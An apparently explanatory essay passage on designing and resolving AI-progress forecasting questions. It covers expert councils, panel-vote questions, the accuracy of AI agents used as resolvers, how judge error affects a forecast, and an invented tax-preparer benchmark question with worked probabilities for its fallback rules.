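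Expert councils can answer questions that no publication covers. Parallel set up its council to rule on what somebody could have built, and on whether success on a new benchmark was comparable to success on an old one. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, relies on a council for questions such as how much computing the largest training run used. The judges' qualifications matter. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* attributes early "passes" of the Turing test, some as far back as the 1960s, mainly to unqualified judges.

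A council also allows a question to accept a named feat "or something equally impressive", so the question still works if developers neglect the named benchmark. But forecasters then have to predict what the council will consider equally impressive. Suppose the named feat has a 20% chance, and there is an independent 90% chance that AI does something else of about the same difficulty. If the council would accept the substitute 60% of the time, the chance of a yes is 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or 63%. If it would accept the substitute only 20% of the time, the chance is 34%.

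### When the forecasters vote

LEAP's panelists decide the outcome of some of the questions they forecast. For AGI, they forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that it exists. An earlier question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match for actual progress. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow.

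The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported these figures as probabilities, for example a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics, including titotal, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid, could answer "23%". So could a panelist who thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for rapid, and otherwise expects no votes for it. Yet the first gives rapid progress no chance of winning the vote, while the second gives it a 23% chance. The second might also answer "0%", because the question didn't say whether to give the average or the most likely share.

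One of the report's authors defended the method, arguing that a vote lets the organisers reward accurate forecasts about something no publication measures. The institute nevertheless corrected the wording, and now reports the percentage of panelists that the average expert expects to choose each scenario.

The scenarios also combine abilities that may develop at different speeds. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. If software improves much faster than robots, a panelist's vote will depend on how much weight they give each.

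A panel of experts can be unaware that a milestone has already been reached. Grace and colleagues explain that AI Impacts repeated all the 2016 tasks in its 2022 survey, whether or not AI had already done them. In 2019 the program Pluribus had beaten top poker players, including a World Series champion, and all three judges that Alexander consulted agreed that this met the poker task. Yet the median forecast for the task in 2022 was 2027. Some respondents may have assumed that nothing on the list had happened yet. But if they meant their answers literally, a vote of leading AI researchers in 2022 would have resolved the question as "no", three years after Pluribus's win.

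### AI as the judge

Bosse and colleagues used three AI agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to resolve their 1,499 questions, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. An expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors. After allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimated that the system was about 95% accurate. A person needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so resolving the full set by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

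Two of the four errors were wrong answers, and the other two were questions that the system should have annulled. The expert thought 3% of the sample needed annulling. At that rate, about 45 of the 1,499 questions would need it, but the system annulled only five. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. They tended to rely on search result snippets without checking whether the question allowed that source. Adding more copies of the same agent wouldn't correct this, because they would all share the same tendency.

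Nobody has shown that AI judges would do as well outside policy and current events, on disputes like the one over the sorting task, where the facts were public and people disagreed about what the words meant.

Any judge's mistakes also affect the best forecast. If the judge reverses the right answer with probability e, a forecaster who believes the chance is q should report

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

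If the judge is wrong 2% of the time, whether or not the milestone was reached, a forecaster who thinks it has a 50% chance of being reached should still report 50%, but one who thinks it has a 1% chance should report about 3%. For a very unlikely milestone, most of the reported probability would then come from the chance that the judge wrongly decides it was reached.

### A complete question for one occupation

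FAOL's standard is doing the work better and more cheaply than people. The invented question below applies that standard to a single occupation, tax preparers.

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system prepares US personal tax returns more accurately and more cheaply than professional preparers |
| Work covered | 300 real cases from the 2026 tax year, which a named institute draws at random from 30 firms and keeps secret. The preparer gets the client's papers and can put questions by text to an actor who plays the client. Meeting clients and signing returns don't count. |
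| Human comparison | 60 randomly chosen preparers with at least three years' experience, who each did ten cases in spring 2027. They had their usual software but no generative AI, and received their usual pay plus a bonus for each correct return. They got 81% right at an average cost of $140. |
| Threshold | At least 86% right, at an average cost below $140 in 2027 dollars, with computing at public prices |
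| Marking | A return is right if the tax due is within $50 of the correct figure. Two accountants mark it without knowing who or what prepared it, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Test conditions | Any harness, the same papers and software, and no human help. Each developer gets one official attempt a year. A system that passes must pass again on 300 reserve cases. |
| Deadline | Before January 1, 2031 (UTC) |
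| If the benchmark is retired | Earlier passes still count. If the main cases leak or the institute withdraws, a second named institute tests systems on the reserve cases, and one pass is enough. |
| If a model is untested | In late 2030 the institute pays to test the three released systems that do best on 50 public practice cases. Five named experts judge whether any unreleased system would have passed. Four votes make a yes. With fewer, the question resolves no. |

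The reserve cases reduce the chance that a system passes by luck. A system exactly as accurate as the preparers would have about a 1.4% chance of scoring at least 86% on 300 cases. If 20 such systems each took the test once, the chance that at least one passed would be about 25%. Requiring a second pass cuts that to less than 1%. A system with a true accuracy of 88% would then fail at least one of the two tests about a quarter of the time, but its developer could try again the next year.

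The experts judge only systems that exist. This criterion is narrower than the 2016 survey's clause because it excludes an AI tax preparer that a lab could have built but didn't. But it means the experts can always ask the developer for a demonstration.

A yes resolution wouldn't mean that tax preparers had lost their jobs. *AI safety forecasting questions* defines automation in a way that is closer to job loss, by comparing the human hours spent on work in 2023 with the hours needed to produce the same output later. It roughly estimates that technology has automated 95% of the secretarial work of 1960. Estimating such a figure for tax preparation could take a small research project, whereas resolving this question takes only a test.

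The two fallbacks for untested models would change the forecast considerably. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a capable system exists by the deadline, a 70% chance that such a system is on sale if it exists, and a 50% chance that anybody pays to test it if the question has no fallbacks. The chance of a yes without the fallbacks is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%. With them, the institute tests every capable system on sale. If the experts also recognise an unreleased one half the time, and wrongly say yes 2% of the time when no capable system exists, the chance of a yes rises to (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.02) ≈ 52%. If the question resolved no, the chance that a capable system existed anyway would be 49% without the fallbacks and 19% with them.
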